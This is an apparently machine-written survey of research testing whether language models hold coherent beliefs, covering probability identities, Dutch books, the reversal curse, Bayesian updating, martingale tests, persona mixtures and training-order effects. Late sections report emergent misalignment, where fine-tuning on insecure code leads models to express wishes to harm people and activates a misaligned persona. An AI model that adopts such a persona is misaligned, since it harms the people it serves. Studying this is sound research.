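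*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends the dimension count to two agents that respond to each other. If the agents have r and s hidden states and the second has x possible actions, joint tracking takes up to rsx − 1 dimensions and separate tracking takes up to r + sx − 2. When r, s and x are all 3, these limits are 26 and 10. The paper also proves that any process with two streams of outputs can be described as two interacting agents, so the existence of such a description is not evidence about a network, although the number of dimensions can be.

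The number of dimensions also depends on the kind of description. According to *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025), some processes need fewer dimensions in a generalised, quantum-like description than in one with ordinary hidden states, and networks learn the smaller description. A prediction based only on ordinary hidden states could therefore fail even if the network tracks the process well.

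### Should an approximate world model pass?

A useful world model may be only approximate or local, so one could object that it should be expected to fail these tests.

The compression test is very strict because it checks 30 continuations for each pair. If continuations are 80 moves long and errors are independent, a model with one inconsistency in about 3,500 moves would fail half the pairs. The random-walk model's score of 0.50 could therefore come from rare errors.

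The same explanation does not work for the model trained on shortest routes, which scored 0.14 with 10 continuations per pair and 0.10 with 30. If the failures had been independent and equally likely for every pair, tripling the number of continuations would have reduced the score to 0.14³, or about 0.003. Instead, most pairs failed quickly and a few kept passing, so the model's errors are systematic.

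A graded measure would be fairer to approximate models. An experimenter could divide the average difference between predictions after two routes to the same state by the average difference after routes to different states. A perfect world model would score 0, and a model whose predictions were unrelated to the state would score about 1.

An experimenter testing a local world model has to specify where it should work. The random-walk model's compression score of 0.983 for nearby destinations is what we would expect from a local map, but choosing the boundary after seeing the scores would be a form of fitting. The experimenter could instead use the training data to choose it. States at least 60 moves into a ride and still at least 20 from the destination made up only 0.1% of the states in ordinary rides, so an experimenter could have excluded them before running the test.

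## Do a model's probabilities belong to one distribution?

If all of a model's answers come from one set of beliefs, the probabilities it gives to related claims must satisfy certain identities, whatever the beliefs are:

| Identity | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Complementation | P(X) + P(not X) = 1 |
| Conjunction rule | P(A and B) ≤ P(A) |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) = P(B given A) P(A) / P(B) |
| Law of total probability | P(X) = P(z) P(X given z) + P(not z) P(X given not z) |
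| Order of factorisation | P(x) P(y given x) = P(y) P(x given y) |

If someone bets according to probabilities that break these rules, a set of bets called a Dutch book can guarantee that they lose money. In an example from *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), an agent gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. The agent should then be willing to pay 1.1 for two tickets, one on each outcome, that together pay out exactly 1. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) restates a known theorem that uses the guaranteed profit from such bets to measure incoherence. If a trader can buy or sell at most one ticket in total, the largest guaranteed profit equals the largest change to any single probability needed to reach the nearest coherent probabilities. Here it is 0.05, because lowering both probabilities by 0.05 makes them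 add up to 1. Checking a large set of related claims for full coherence is NP-complete, so practical tests check a few claims at a time.

### Why the chain rule tests nothing within one model

A language model outputs next-token probabilities, so the probability it gives the two-token text "x y" is P(x) P(y given x) by definition, and there is no second way to measure it. An experimenter could calculate the probability that the first token is x given that the second is y, but only by applying Bayes' rule to the same numbers, so the results would satisfy the chain rule even if the network's weights were random.

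A real test needs two measurements that arithmetic alone does not force to be consistent. The experimenter can train separate models on the same texts in different orders, or ask one model about related claims in separate prompts. "It will rain" and "It will not rain" are different strings, and the laws of probability for strings do not require any relation between a model's responses to them. Tests with separate prompts must therefore also assume that the measured number is the model's probability for the claim, not for a particular wording, and that the wording of a question is not evidence about the answer.

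### Forward, backward and shuffled text

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) took the first approach in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*. They trained 27 GPT-2 models of three sizes on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, with each model reading the tokens forwards, backwards or in a fixed shuffled order. For three tokens, the backward product P(x₃) P(x₂ given x₃) P(x₁ given x₂ and x₃) equals their joint probability, and so does the product in any other order. Models that have learned the true distribution must therefore have the same perplexity, a measure of prediction error calculated from this product. Several earlier comparisons had broken the conditions of the proof, for example by building a new set of tokens from the reversed text.

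On 9,413 held-out texts, the perplexities of the forward and backward models had a correlation above 0.99. Some correlation is expected, because some texts are harder to predict in any order. The forward models did slightly but consistently better, and the gap grew with model size. The average gap was 0.19 times the standard deviation of the gaps for individual texts in the smallest models, and 0.67 times in the largest. The shuffled models did worse by more than two standard deviations. Luo and colleagues trace the differences to attention, which favours neighbouring tokens and those at the far end of the context, while shuffling separates words that belong together.

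Each of these models still has a coherent distribution over texts. The equality fails because the models did not all learn the same distribution. This is evidence about the architecture and training, not about contradictory beliefs inside a model.

### The reversal curse

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often could not answer questions that start from B. They called this the reversal curse. For example, a model might learn that the fictional Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey through Time" but fail to name her when asked who directed the film.

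In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) treat this as one case of a broader failure, in which the probability a model gives a sequence depends on the order in which it predicts the parts. In a task with made-up pairs of keys and values, a model trained on ordinary next-token prediction was 100% accurate at predicting values from keys and 0% accurate at predicting keys from values.

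The probabilities such a model assigns to strings obey every identity of probability theory. An experimenter could put each candidate name before "is the director of" and see which makes the film's title most probable. If the candidates were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule would then pick out Barrington. The model contains this information but does not use it when the question begins with the film, so its answers fail a test of invariance between two ways of stating one fact.

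This test is fair only if the two statements are equivalent. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the names in a sentence does not always give a valid inverse. "Alice likes Bob" implies "Bob is liked by Alice", but not "Bob likes Alice".

The reversal curse follows from the training objective. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves for a simplified model that training only on forward statements gives the right reverse answer no advantage over wrong ones. In Kitouni and colleagues' task, adding texts with all their tokens reversed did not help, because names of several tokens then come out backwards. Training the network to fill in a randomly hidden share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, gave 100% accuracy in both directions, but 68% on a harder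 task, naming a fictional person from a birth date.

A network that passes the reversal test after such training may still not have a single record of each fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two training methods that hide tokens. Networks trained with either method reversed facts with 17% to 100% accuracy on three datasets, but accuracy fell to 0% if training never required the network to predict the first-named item. The activation for a forward fact was far from the activation for its reverse. When the training added hidden tokens to ordinary next-token prediction, a linear probe could not distinguish the difference between the activations for a fact and its reverse from the difference between the activations for two unrelated facts.

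Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the networks probably store the two directions as separate entries. The result of removing the first-named item from the prediction targets supports this. The distances between activations are weaker evidence, because they are measured just before the network answers. One activation has to produce "Barrington" and the other the film's title, so they could differ even if both drew on a shared record in an earlier layer.

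### Updating on evidence

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested Bayes' rule with separate prompts. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading "social observers". Bayes' rule in logarithms predicts

> log posterior odds − log prior odds = log likelihood ratio.

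The left-hand side is how far the evidence moves the model from one author towards the other. To get the right-hand side, the experimenter names the author first in the prompt and measures how probable the evidence becomes. This requires the auxiliary assumption that the order in which people mention the author and the evidence carries no information.

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two sides. Over 6,460 combinations, it ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for the largest Llama and Qwen models tested, and generally rose with model size. But a model that always updated by a tenth of the right amount would score 1, so even a perfect correlation doesn't show that the two sides are equal.

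The gradient of the observed updates against the expected ones tests the equality more directly. It should be 1, but it was between 0.30 and 0.48 in the models for which Imran and colleagues report it. With a gradient of 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by 8 multiplies them by only about 2.7. Noise in the likelihoods also flattens the gradient, but probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall. If the noise is independent of the other quantities, the true gradient is at most the measured one divided by the squared correlation. This upper limit is between 0.74 and 0.93 for the largest model in each of the five families.

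These models had at most 14.8 billion parameters and no post-training. The study also has no baseline from randomly initialised networks, so it is unclear how much of the correlation comes from learned beliefs. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compares models' updated beliefs with the product of their own priors and likelihoods. As its title indicates, chat models do not reliably pass such tests either.

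### Negations, conjunctions and sums

Recent models rarely break the conjunction rule. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports violations in 0% of English items for Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10% for Mistral Large. All five did worse on a test of whether probabilities keep moving in one direction as a factor grows stronger, with reversals in 28% to 33% of cases. That test also depends on an assumption about the world, since the laws of probability do not require a stronger factor to have a larger effect.

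Equalities are harder to satisfy. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used 160 items with three possible labels, such as whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They asked separately whether each label was right and whether it was wrong. These two probabilities should add up to 1, a rule called complementation. Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, missed this by 0.064 on average, and variation between repeats of the same question would account for only about 0.013. Its probabilities that each of the three labels was right added up to 1.14 on average, though they should also total 1.

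The results for the language model Qwen3.8-27B depended on how the experimenters obtained its probabilities. The average error was 0.293 when they used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. In 196 of 480 pairs, the model answered "no" both to a statement and to its negation. For instance, it gave "the label is entailment" an average probability of 0.11 and "the label is not entailment" an average of 0.42. When the model wrote its probabilities out as numbers, the average error was 0.122 and the sums were usually too high instead of too low. The weights were the same, so at least part of the incoherence comes from the method of measurement. *Asking Is Not Enough* (Kim and Kang, 2026) likewise found that comparisons between token probabilities and stated confidence depend on choices that researchers seldom report, such as which answer string they score.

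Coherence also differs from calibration, which requires that claims given a probability of 70% turn out true 70% of the time. *Rethinking LLM Confidence* (Matta, Naphade and Zou) found that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time, and that common ways of improving calibration left these violations unchanged.

### A direct answer and a sum over hidden causes

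Potash (*Latent Coherence*, 2026) tested whether seven current models' probabilities satisfy the law of total probability. The motivation was Scientist AI, a proposal from the organisation LawZero for a system that makes predictions but does not pursue goals. LawZero's training method penalises inconsistent probabilities, and Potash wanted to know whether models trained without this penalty were already consistent.

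Each item gives the model some records from which it has to infer a hidden variable z. There are four families:

- **Source:** news sources with known track records report on a claim, and z is whether a source is careful or careless.
- **Diagnostic:** an engineer has logged a machine's symptoms, and z is which of three faults it has.
- **Causal:** a table gives outcomes with and without a treatment, and z is a factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. The question is what would happen if someone imposed the treatment.
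- **HoVer:** a claim about invented people and organisations has several parts, and z is either whether a linking part is true or whether a source is careful.

All items except the causal ones come in two versions, one that states every probability and one that uses only words such as "usually". For a variable with K states, the model answers 1 + 2K questions in separate conversations: the probability of the target event X, the probability of each state, and the probability of X given each state.

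Suppose the model says that a source is careful with probability 0.6, that X has probability 0.9 if the source is careful, and that X has probability 0.3 if it is careless. These answers imply

> P(X) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66.

If the model directly answers 0.75, the gap is nine percentage points. Potash measures this gap in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where a change from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%. The residual is log(0.75/0.25) − log(0.66/0.34) = 1.10 − 0.66 ≈ 0.44.

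A residual could come from a contradiction or from answers that vary with the wording. Potash therefore asked some items in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". If σ² is the average variance between wordings, averaging three residuals leaves noise with variance σ²/3. Subtracting this from the mean squared average gives the square of the persistent residual:

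> persistent² = mean of (average residual)² − σ²/3.

If every item had residuals of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the noise would be 0.1 and the persistent residual 0.40. If every item had residuals of 0.4, 0.1 and −0.5, the noise would be 0.46 and the estimated persistent residual 0, although individual answers would look just as incoherent. The noise also includes random variation between runs, because the model answered each wording only once.

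| Model | Mean residual (absolute) | Wording noise | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Error against the truth | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.47 | 7,200 |
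| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.50 | 1,100 |

The mean residuals of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 correspond to only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Gemini and GLM have the same mean residual, but GLM's comes mostly from unstable answers, so averaging over several runs would reduce it. Gemini's answers contradict each other however the question is worded. The persistent residuals differ from item to item, so adding a fixed correction to a model's answers would not remove them.

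With a tolerance of 0.15 set in advance (nearly four percentage points around 50%), GPT-6.1 Sol would pass even though its persistent residual is significantly above zero. The result for GLM would be inconclusive, because its interval runs from 0 to 0.25. The intervals are wide because they are based on only 83 cases. The three wordings are also very similar, so a larger change of wording might alter the split.

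### Coherence through calculation

Accurate answers are automatically coherent, because if the direct answer and the sum over hidden causes are both within 0.1 of the truth, they are within 0.2 of each other. When Potash stated every probability in the source and diagnostic items, no model's mean residual exceeded 0.055. These small residuals show that the models can do the calculation, but not that their answers come from a common store of beliefs.

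The two routes gave different probabilities on one causal item. DeepSeek wrongly gave 0.6735 as the probability that a battery would keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly. That is exactly the proportion that kept their capacity among batteries that were in fact charged slowly, which came mostly from a better production line. DeepSeek's answers to the separate questions were all correct and implied 0.605.

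The items described in words are more informative, because the models have to supply the numbers themselves. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers differ from the truth by 0.34 on average but from each other by only 0.08, so its two routes tend to produce the same error. This could happen if the model assigned "usually" the same number in every conversation and then calculated correctly. The pass would then be evidence that the model interprets the words consistently across conversations, not that it stores a probability for X.

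Filbry and colleagues provide stronger evidence that written calculation matters. They invented classes of proteins, gave models all the relevant probabilities and asked for updated beliefs after each experiment. Without reasoning text, the models' answers soon diverged from Bayes' rule. Newer models that produced reasoning text came close to the exact answer by writing out the likelihoods and applying the rule, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes. Filbry and colleagues tested three of the models with and without reasoning text, so the improvement came from the text rather than from different weights.

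Longer reasoning did not make Potash's models more coherent, in comparisons across models or across wordings of the same question. This is not evidence against calculation as the explanation, because a correct calculation can be short.

Earlier answers in the same conversation have a similar effect. Filbry and colleagues asked three models about future events and looked for Dutch books in the answers. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, they found a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked them in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. They suggest that the models can apply the rules but lack a persistent common representation. The first claim is convincing, because a model that has just given an event a probability of 0.7 only has to subtract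 that from 1 to get the probability that it won't happen. The second claim needs an estimate of noise like Potash's, because answers that vary around coherent values can also produce Dutch books.

### Passing without informative beliefs

A model that gives every claim a probability of 0.5 satisfies complementation perfectly. It would also pass Potash's test whenever the hidden variable has two states, though comparing its probabilities with the truth would reveal its errors. *Coherence Under Commitment* (Mohammad and Hasan, 2026) describes a test that is even easier to pass. It counts only cases where the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to more than 1, so a model can avoid every violation by committing to neither.

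A model can also pass a coherence test by being extremely confident, because giving 1 to a claim and 0 to its negation satisfies the identity even when the claim is false. Dragonevskiy trained a model with 7 billion parameters to be coherent and found almost no incoherence afterward, but the model was also almost completely certain on most items. A coherence test therefore needs a second test that checks whether the probabilities distinguish true claims from false ones, much as the compression test for world models needed the distinction test.

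A model can also be trained to satisfy the identities. Dragonevskiy penalised a model for every bet that would make a guaranteed profit against it, which reduced violations of complementation about a hundredfold. Half of the first runs ended in uninformative answers, and adding a term that rewarded calibration fixed this. Matta and colleagues trained a model in a similar way and improved its coherence more than training on correct answers did. After such training, a small residual on the same kind of question is a result of fitting, but both studies also report some improvement on kinds of question not used in training.

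### Stated probabilities and internal states

Even informative, coherent answers may not reflect a stable internal state. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a game in which the model secretly chooses an item and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The model's choice can change while its answers remain consistent. For example, if the choice changes from a dog to a cat, the earlier answers that the animal has four legs and is a common pet are still true.

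Another way to check a model's stated probabilities is to compare them with its decisions. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) found that models often bet against predictions in which they had high confidence. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. If the stated probability captures everything the model knows about the condition, the diagnosis should contain no further information about the patient's true state. The diagnoses did contain further information for all 16 combinations of four models and four medical tasks, though only a little for the strongest models.

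Yamin and colleagues also tested the law of total probability by withholding one fact about the patient and then supplying each of its possible values. The models' inconsistencies were typically much larger than those of a simple statistical predictor, and those whose decisions best matched their stated probabilities were not necessarily the most coherent. A model can act on incoherent stated probabilities, or state coherent ones without acting on them. Yamin and colleagues describe passing their decision tests as closer to failing to falsify a reported belief than to proving it.

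### When perfect imitation is incoherent

*Are language models rational?* (2024) questions whether we should expect models to be coherent at all, because they learn from texts that contradict each other. Andreas imagines an encyclopedia written by groups with different beliefs. A model that imitates it well has to affirm a claim in one article and deny it in another.

Dragonevskiy calculates the consequence for a simple case. Two equally common authors disagree about a claim, and each uses a characteristic style 80% of the time and the other's style 20% of the time. A perfect predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.8 after a question in the first style and 0.2 after one in the second. A trader who buys at 0.2 and sells at 0.8 makes a certain profit of 0.6. More data or a larger network would not change this, because the predictor is already perfect. Its probabilities differ because style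 is evidence about who is writing. The case violates the auxiliary assumption that the wording of a question carries no information about the answer.

This explanation is plausible for questions about disputed facts asked in different formats or languages, but less plausible for Gemini's persistent residuals, because Potash's items are about invented names, give the same records every time and differ only slightly in wording.

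## What a mixture of characters implies about successive predictions

If the style of a text is evidence about its author, a model that imitates authors should revise its predictions as the text reveals more about who is writing. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, express this as a mixture. With a sum in place of their integral, the formula is

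> p(text | context) = Σ_z p(z | context) p(text | z, context).

Here z is the author's state, including emotions, beliefs and goals that the text doesn't state. The model averages the different continuations that possible authors would write, giving more weight to authors who were more likely to produce the context. Earlier descriptions of language models as simulators of characters used essentially the same formula.

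### Why the formula predicts nothing by itself

We can write any distribution as a mixture of this kind. For example, we can assign to every possible text an author z who always writes that text, and let p(z) be the probability that the model gives to z's text. The mixture then reproduces the model's predictions exactly, even if the network's weights are random. A single author who writes with the model's own probabilities would also reproduce them. *R²A* (2026) uses a similar formula for models that play assigned personas, and notes that the formula does not require separate modules for choosing a persona and acting it out.

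To get a prediction, we have to restrict the authors. Suppose someone asks an author a series of yes-or-no questions of the same kind. The author stays the same throughout. Given the author, each answer is independent of the others and has the same probability of being "yes". The probability of a sequence of answers is then

> p(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_z p(z) p(x₁ | z) ⋯ p(xₙ | z).

Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so "yes, no, no" is exactly as probable as "no, no, yes". Sequences with this property are called exchangeable. Bruno de Finetti proved the converse, that if a sequence can continue indefinitely and stay exchangeable, it is a mixture of authors of this restricted kind.

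### From exchangeability to a martingale

After any number of answers, the next answer and the one after it must have the same probability of being "yes", because swapping them changes nothing. Call this probability q. By the law of total probability, we can also calculate it for the later answer by averaging over the two possible next answers, so

> q = q × (prediction after a "yes") + (1 − q) × (prediction after a "no").

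The current prediction must equal the average of the predictions that could follow it. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

For example, suppose one author says "yes" with probability 0.9, another says it with probability 0.2, and the two are equally likely at first. The first prediction is (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55.

| Next answer | Its probability | New probability of the first author | New prediction |
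|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.55 | 0.45/0.55 = 0.818 | 0.773 |
| no | 0.45 | 0.05/0.45 = 0.111 | 0.278 |

The weighted average of the new predictions is 0.55 × 0.773 + 0.45 × 0.278 = 0.55 again.

The averaging is only arithmetic, like the chain rule within one model, but the probability of "yes" can still differ between the next answer and the one after it. For example, if a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 for the first answer, then 0.8 for the second after a "yes" and 0.35 after a "no", the second answer has about a 60% chance of being "yes", although nothing distinguishes it from the first.

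A model can pass the martingale test without being exchangeable. Suppose its prediction moves a fifth of the way towards 1 after each "yes" and a fifth of the way towards 0 after each "no". Starting from 0.55, it goes to 0.64 or 0.44, and the probability-weighted average is still 0.55. But its prediction is 0.512 after "yes, no" and 0.552 after "no, yes", because recent answers count for more. With the two authors, it would be 0.452 in either order. Shuffling the evidence is therefore a stricter test than checking averages. A model that always predicts 0.55 passes both tests, so an experimenter also has to check that the model learns from the answers.

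### The martingale test on models from 2020 to 2023

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) illustrates the test with a drug trial. Halfway through a trial with 100 patients, a company asks a language model to invent results for the remaining 50. The invented results add no new information, so they should not change the model's average forecast for the next real patient.

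To test the martingale property, researchers gave models values from a known random process and had them generate many continuations. If the property holds, the average should not drift as the continuation gets longer, and a generated value should be no more closely related to the next value than to later ones. The researchers ran a Bayesian model through the same procedure to see how much variation to expect, and counted any result outside the Bayesian model's 95% interval as a violation.

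The models were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. One task used zeros and ones, with the probability of a one set at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Another used normally distributed numbers. The third described patients in words. Half had a symptom, and a disease was present in 70% of patients with the symptom and 30% of those without it.

| Task | Values given | Values generated | Result |
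|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros and ones | 50 | 25 | mostly within the intervals, except for GPT-4 at 0.3 and 0.5 |
| Zeros and ones | 50 | 100 | more frequent violations |
| Normal distribution with mean −1 | 100 | 50 | clear violations by every model except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients | 80 | 40 | violations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

Another check tested whether the models' uncertainty shrank with more data, which a model that ignored the data would fail. Uncertainty shrank at close to the Bayesian rate in the larger GPT-3 and Mistral, but too slowly in Llama-2 and GPT-3.5.

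Falck and colleagues concluded that these models do not learn from examples in a Bayesian way. Small errors accumulate over long continuations, as in the compression test for world models, so the failures there are the least surprising part of the evidence. The failures on shorter continuations are harder to explain this way.

The weak point in testing persona simulation this way is the assumption that each simulated author's answers are independent of one another. People who make up random digits tend to avoid long runs, so their digits are not exchangeable, and a model that imitated them perfectly would fail the test. The results therefore rule out a mixture of authors whose answers are independent, but not a mixture of authors who choose digits the way people do.

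GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also did worse than the larger GPT-3 on zeros and ones, which Falck and colleagues suggest may be due to post-training. Kang and colleagues expect the mixture to describe only pre-trained models, since post-training trains a model to use one voice in every context. They compared seven pre-trained models with their post-trained versions, using an equality that needs no fitting. A model that has learned how people write should predict human replies about as well as its own. The pre-trained models came close to this, but the post-trained ones predicted human replies much less well than their own. This shows that post-training moved the models away from human writing, but even an exact match would not show that the pre-trained models track individual authors.

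### Does the order of evidence matter in later models?

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but propose measuring how far a model falls short by counting the extra bits per symbol it needs compared with an ideal Bayesian predictor. After 256 zeros and ones, the excess was 0.020 bits per symbol for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for the 14-billion-parameter version, with 1% of uniform guessing mixed into the predictions to prevent extreme penalties. The predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies in the prompt, especially after few examples.

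This replaces a strict equality with a tolerance. The figure of 0.020 bits is easier to judge as a difference in probability. The smaller model's predictions were about four percentage points from the Bayesian ones on average, so two random orderings of the same evidence could still give predictions up to eight points apart on average. Chlon and colleagues trace the order effects to positional encoding, the part of the network that represents each token's position. That suggests a limit of the architecture rather than a change in the model's estimate of who the author is.

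*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applies a related test to written reasoning. Another language model judged how strongly each step of a model's reasoning supported a claim. The test was whether the initial belief predicted the direction of change, which it should not do for a Bayesian reasoner. In 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. Random errors by the judge would have the opposite effect, because an initial belief that the judge overestimates will seem to fall later. The result could still arise if the judge reads tentative opening remarks as less committed than they are. Even if the models do become more entrenched, this would not count against persona simulation, since human authors often argue themselves further into their opinions.

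In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) shuffled the order of the evidence. In their task, a model recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds and learns after each round which flight the user preferred. They compared two versions of Gemma-2 9B, one trained to copy the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant and the other trained on the users' true choices. In the final round, the first version agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%. Neither figure changed significantly when the first four rounds were reordered, and beliefs read from the activations with trained probes did not depend on the order either.

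A model could change many individual recommendations after the earlier rounds are shuffled and still be right equally often, so how often it gives the same recommendation in both orders would be a better measure of order invariance than equal accuracy. The original Gemma model was near chance in both orders, so it passed the equal-accuracy test without having learned the task. Both kinds of training also rewarded order invariance, because neither the Bayesian assistant's recommendation nor the user's true choice depends on the order of the earlier rounds.

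### Fine-tuning as conditioning

The same reasoning applies to training if, as Marks and colleagues propose, each post-training episode is evidence about the Assistant's persona. If episode i trains the model to give the reply yᵢ to the prompt xᵢ, exact conditioning would mean

> p(z | episodes) ∝ p(z) p(y₁ | x₁, z) ⋯ p(yₙ | xₙ, z).

The order of the factors does not matter, so two copies of a network trained on the same episodes in opposite orders should end up with the same Assistant. Marks and colleagues say only that post-training "can be viewed as" such an update, so this prediction tests a stricter claim than theirs.

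The prediction about order is still useful, because many other predictions about personas depend on guesses about which characters behave in which ways. For example, models trained to write insecure code sometimes start expressing a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain this by arguing that someone who inserts security holes for no reason is more likely to be malicious. A commenter on their essay objected that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. Marks replied that the training examples looked deliberate rather than careless. The prediction about order avoids this dispute because it holds whatever probability each character has of writing insecure code.

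### What gradient descent does to order

Gradient descent, the basic method for training networks, makes order matter even if no characters are involved. Let g_A be the gradient of the error on dataset A, and let H_A be the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how that gradient changes as the weights change. A step of size η on A moves the weights by −ηg_A. The gradient for B is then approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A, so a step on B takes the weights from their starting point θ₀ to

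> θ_AB ≈ θ₀ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A.

Subtracting the result for the opposite order leaves the formula that Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, uses to predict order effects:

> θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

For example, suppose one weight starts at 0. Let the error on A be ½(w − 1)² and the error on B be ½(w + 1)², so A pulls the weight towards 1 and B pulls it towards −1. With η = 0.1, the weight ends at −0.01 if A comes first and at 0.01 if B comes first. The later dataset has slightly more influence. If η is five times as large, the gap between the two results is 25 times as large.

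*The training example Lie bracket* contrasts neural network training with an ideal learner, whose final predictions would not depend on the order of independent examples. A network can be tested for this property by swapping the order of training examples and checking whether its final predictions change. Gradient steps commute to first order in the step size, so a network trained with sufficiently small steps will pass this test whether or not its training resembles conditioning on evidence about a character. Failing the test rules out exact conditioning but is not evidence against the network representing characters.

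Sweeney used the formula to predict which order of two datasets would give a lower error on a third. With one step on each dataset, the predictions were right 98.1% of the time for instruction tuning and 98.9% for training on preferred and rejected replies. With 20 steps on each, they were right 73.1% and 72.2% of the time. In *Commutator Memory* (2026), Sweeney also compared pairs of models after one step on each dataset and identified which model had seen which order in 92% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. With AdamW, a widely used training method that keeps running averages of past gradients, the difference between the two orders shrinks in proportion to η rather than η², so the effect of order may be larger in practice.

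### Order effects in full-length training

*Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on four customer-support tasks in succession. The model's final score for classifying customers' intentions was 25.9 when that task came first and 98.9 when it came last. Marks and colleagues interpret training a new skill as teaching the network that the Assistant has that skill. On that view, conditioning can't explain the drop, because learning to write chatbot replies is no evidence that the Assistant cannot classify requests.

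The size of the effect depends on which parameters training can change. When the same study trained only a small set of added parameters (low-rank adaptation), the model still scored 78.6 on the task it had learned first. In *Synergy over Discrepancy* (2025), each stage of training changed only its own block of added parameters, and reversing the order of two stages changed the scores by at most 0.2 points. The evidence about the Assistant would be the same in all these cases, so the differences come from the optimisation.

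Experiments on character traits also show that the training method matters. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt found that low-rank adaptation on insecure code activated a misaligned persona in a model with 32 billion parameters, while training all the parameters on the same data did not. Exact conditioning would give the same persona both times. The same paper describes an experiment on training order where a re-aligned model could become misaligned again once the aligned answers were as long as the risky ones. Comparisons of training order therefore need to match the amount of text in each stage as well as the number of examples.

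One could defend conditioning by supposing that the Assistant changes over time, so that later episodes are better evidence about its present character. Networks do retain some information about when they learned something. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), probes distinguished material from the first and last of six training stages with about 85% accuracy after low-rank adaptation, but their accuracy fell to chance when the stages were mixed. However, if the Assistant can change in any way, the mixture can again accommodate every result. This defense therefore needs a rule, fixed before the experiment, for how quickly old evidence loses its value.

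A commenter on Marks and colleagues' essay suggested an experiment with two invented assistants. John likes football, Renaissance art and the beach, and Sam likes basketball, Dutch art and the beach. The experimenter trains a model on documents about John, then on documents about Sam, and finally trains it to like the beach. Training a second copy with the first two stages reversed would make this a test with no fitted parameters, because under exact conditioning both copies should be equally likely to prefer football. Repeating the comparison with smaller gradient steps would show whether any difference shrinks as the formula for gradient descent predicts.

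### Changing the characters instead of their weights

Conditioning also implies that training changes how probable each character is, but not how a given character behaves. If an experimenter tells the model exactly which character to play, its answers should be the same before and after training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning makes these answers change because it damages the network's ability to simulate different personas, in addition to making bad ones more likely. It compares questionnaire answers given in various roles before and after training, with harmless fine-tuning as a control. But a short role description leaves much about the character open, so some change in the answers could still come from shifts in the probabilities of the characters that fit it.

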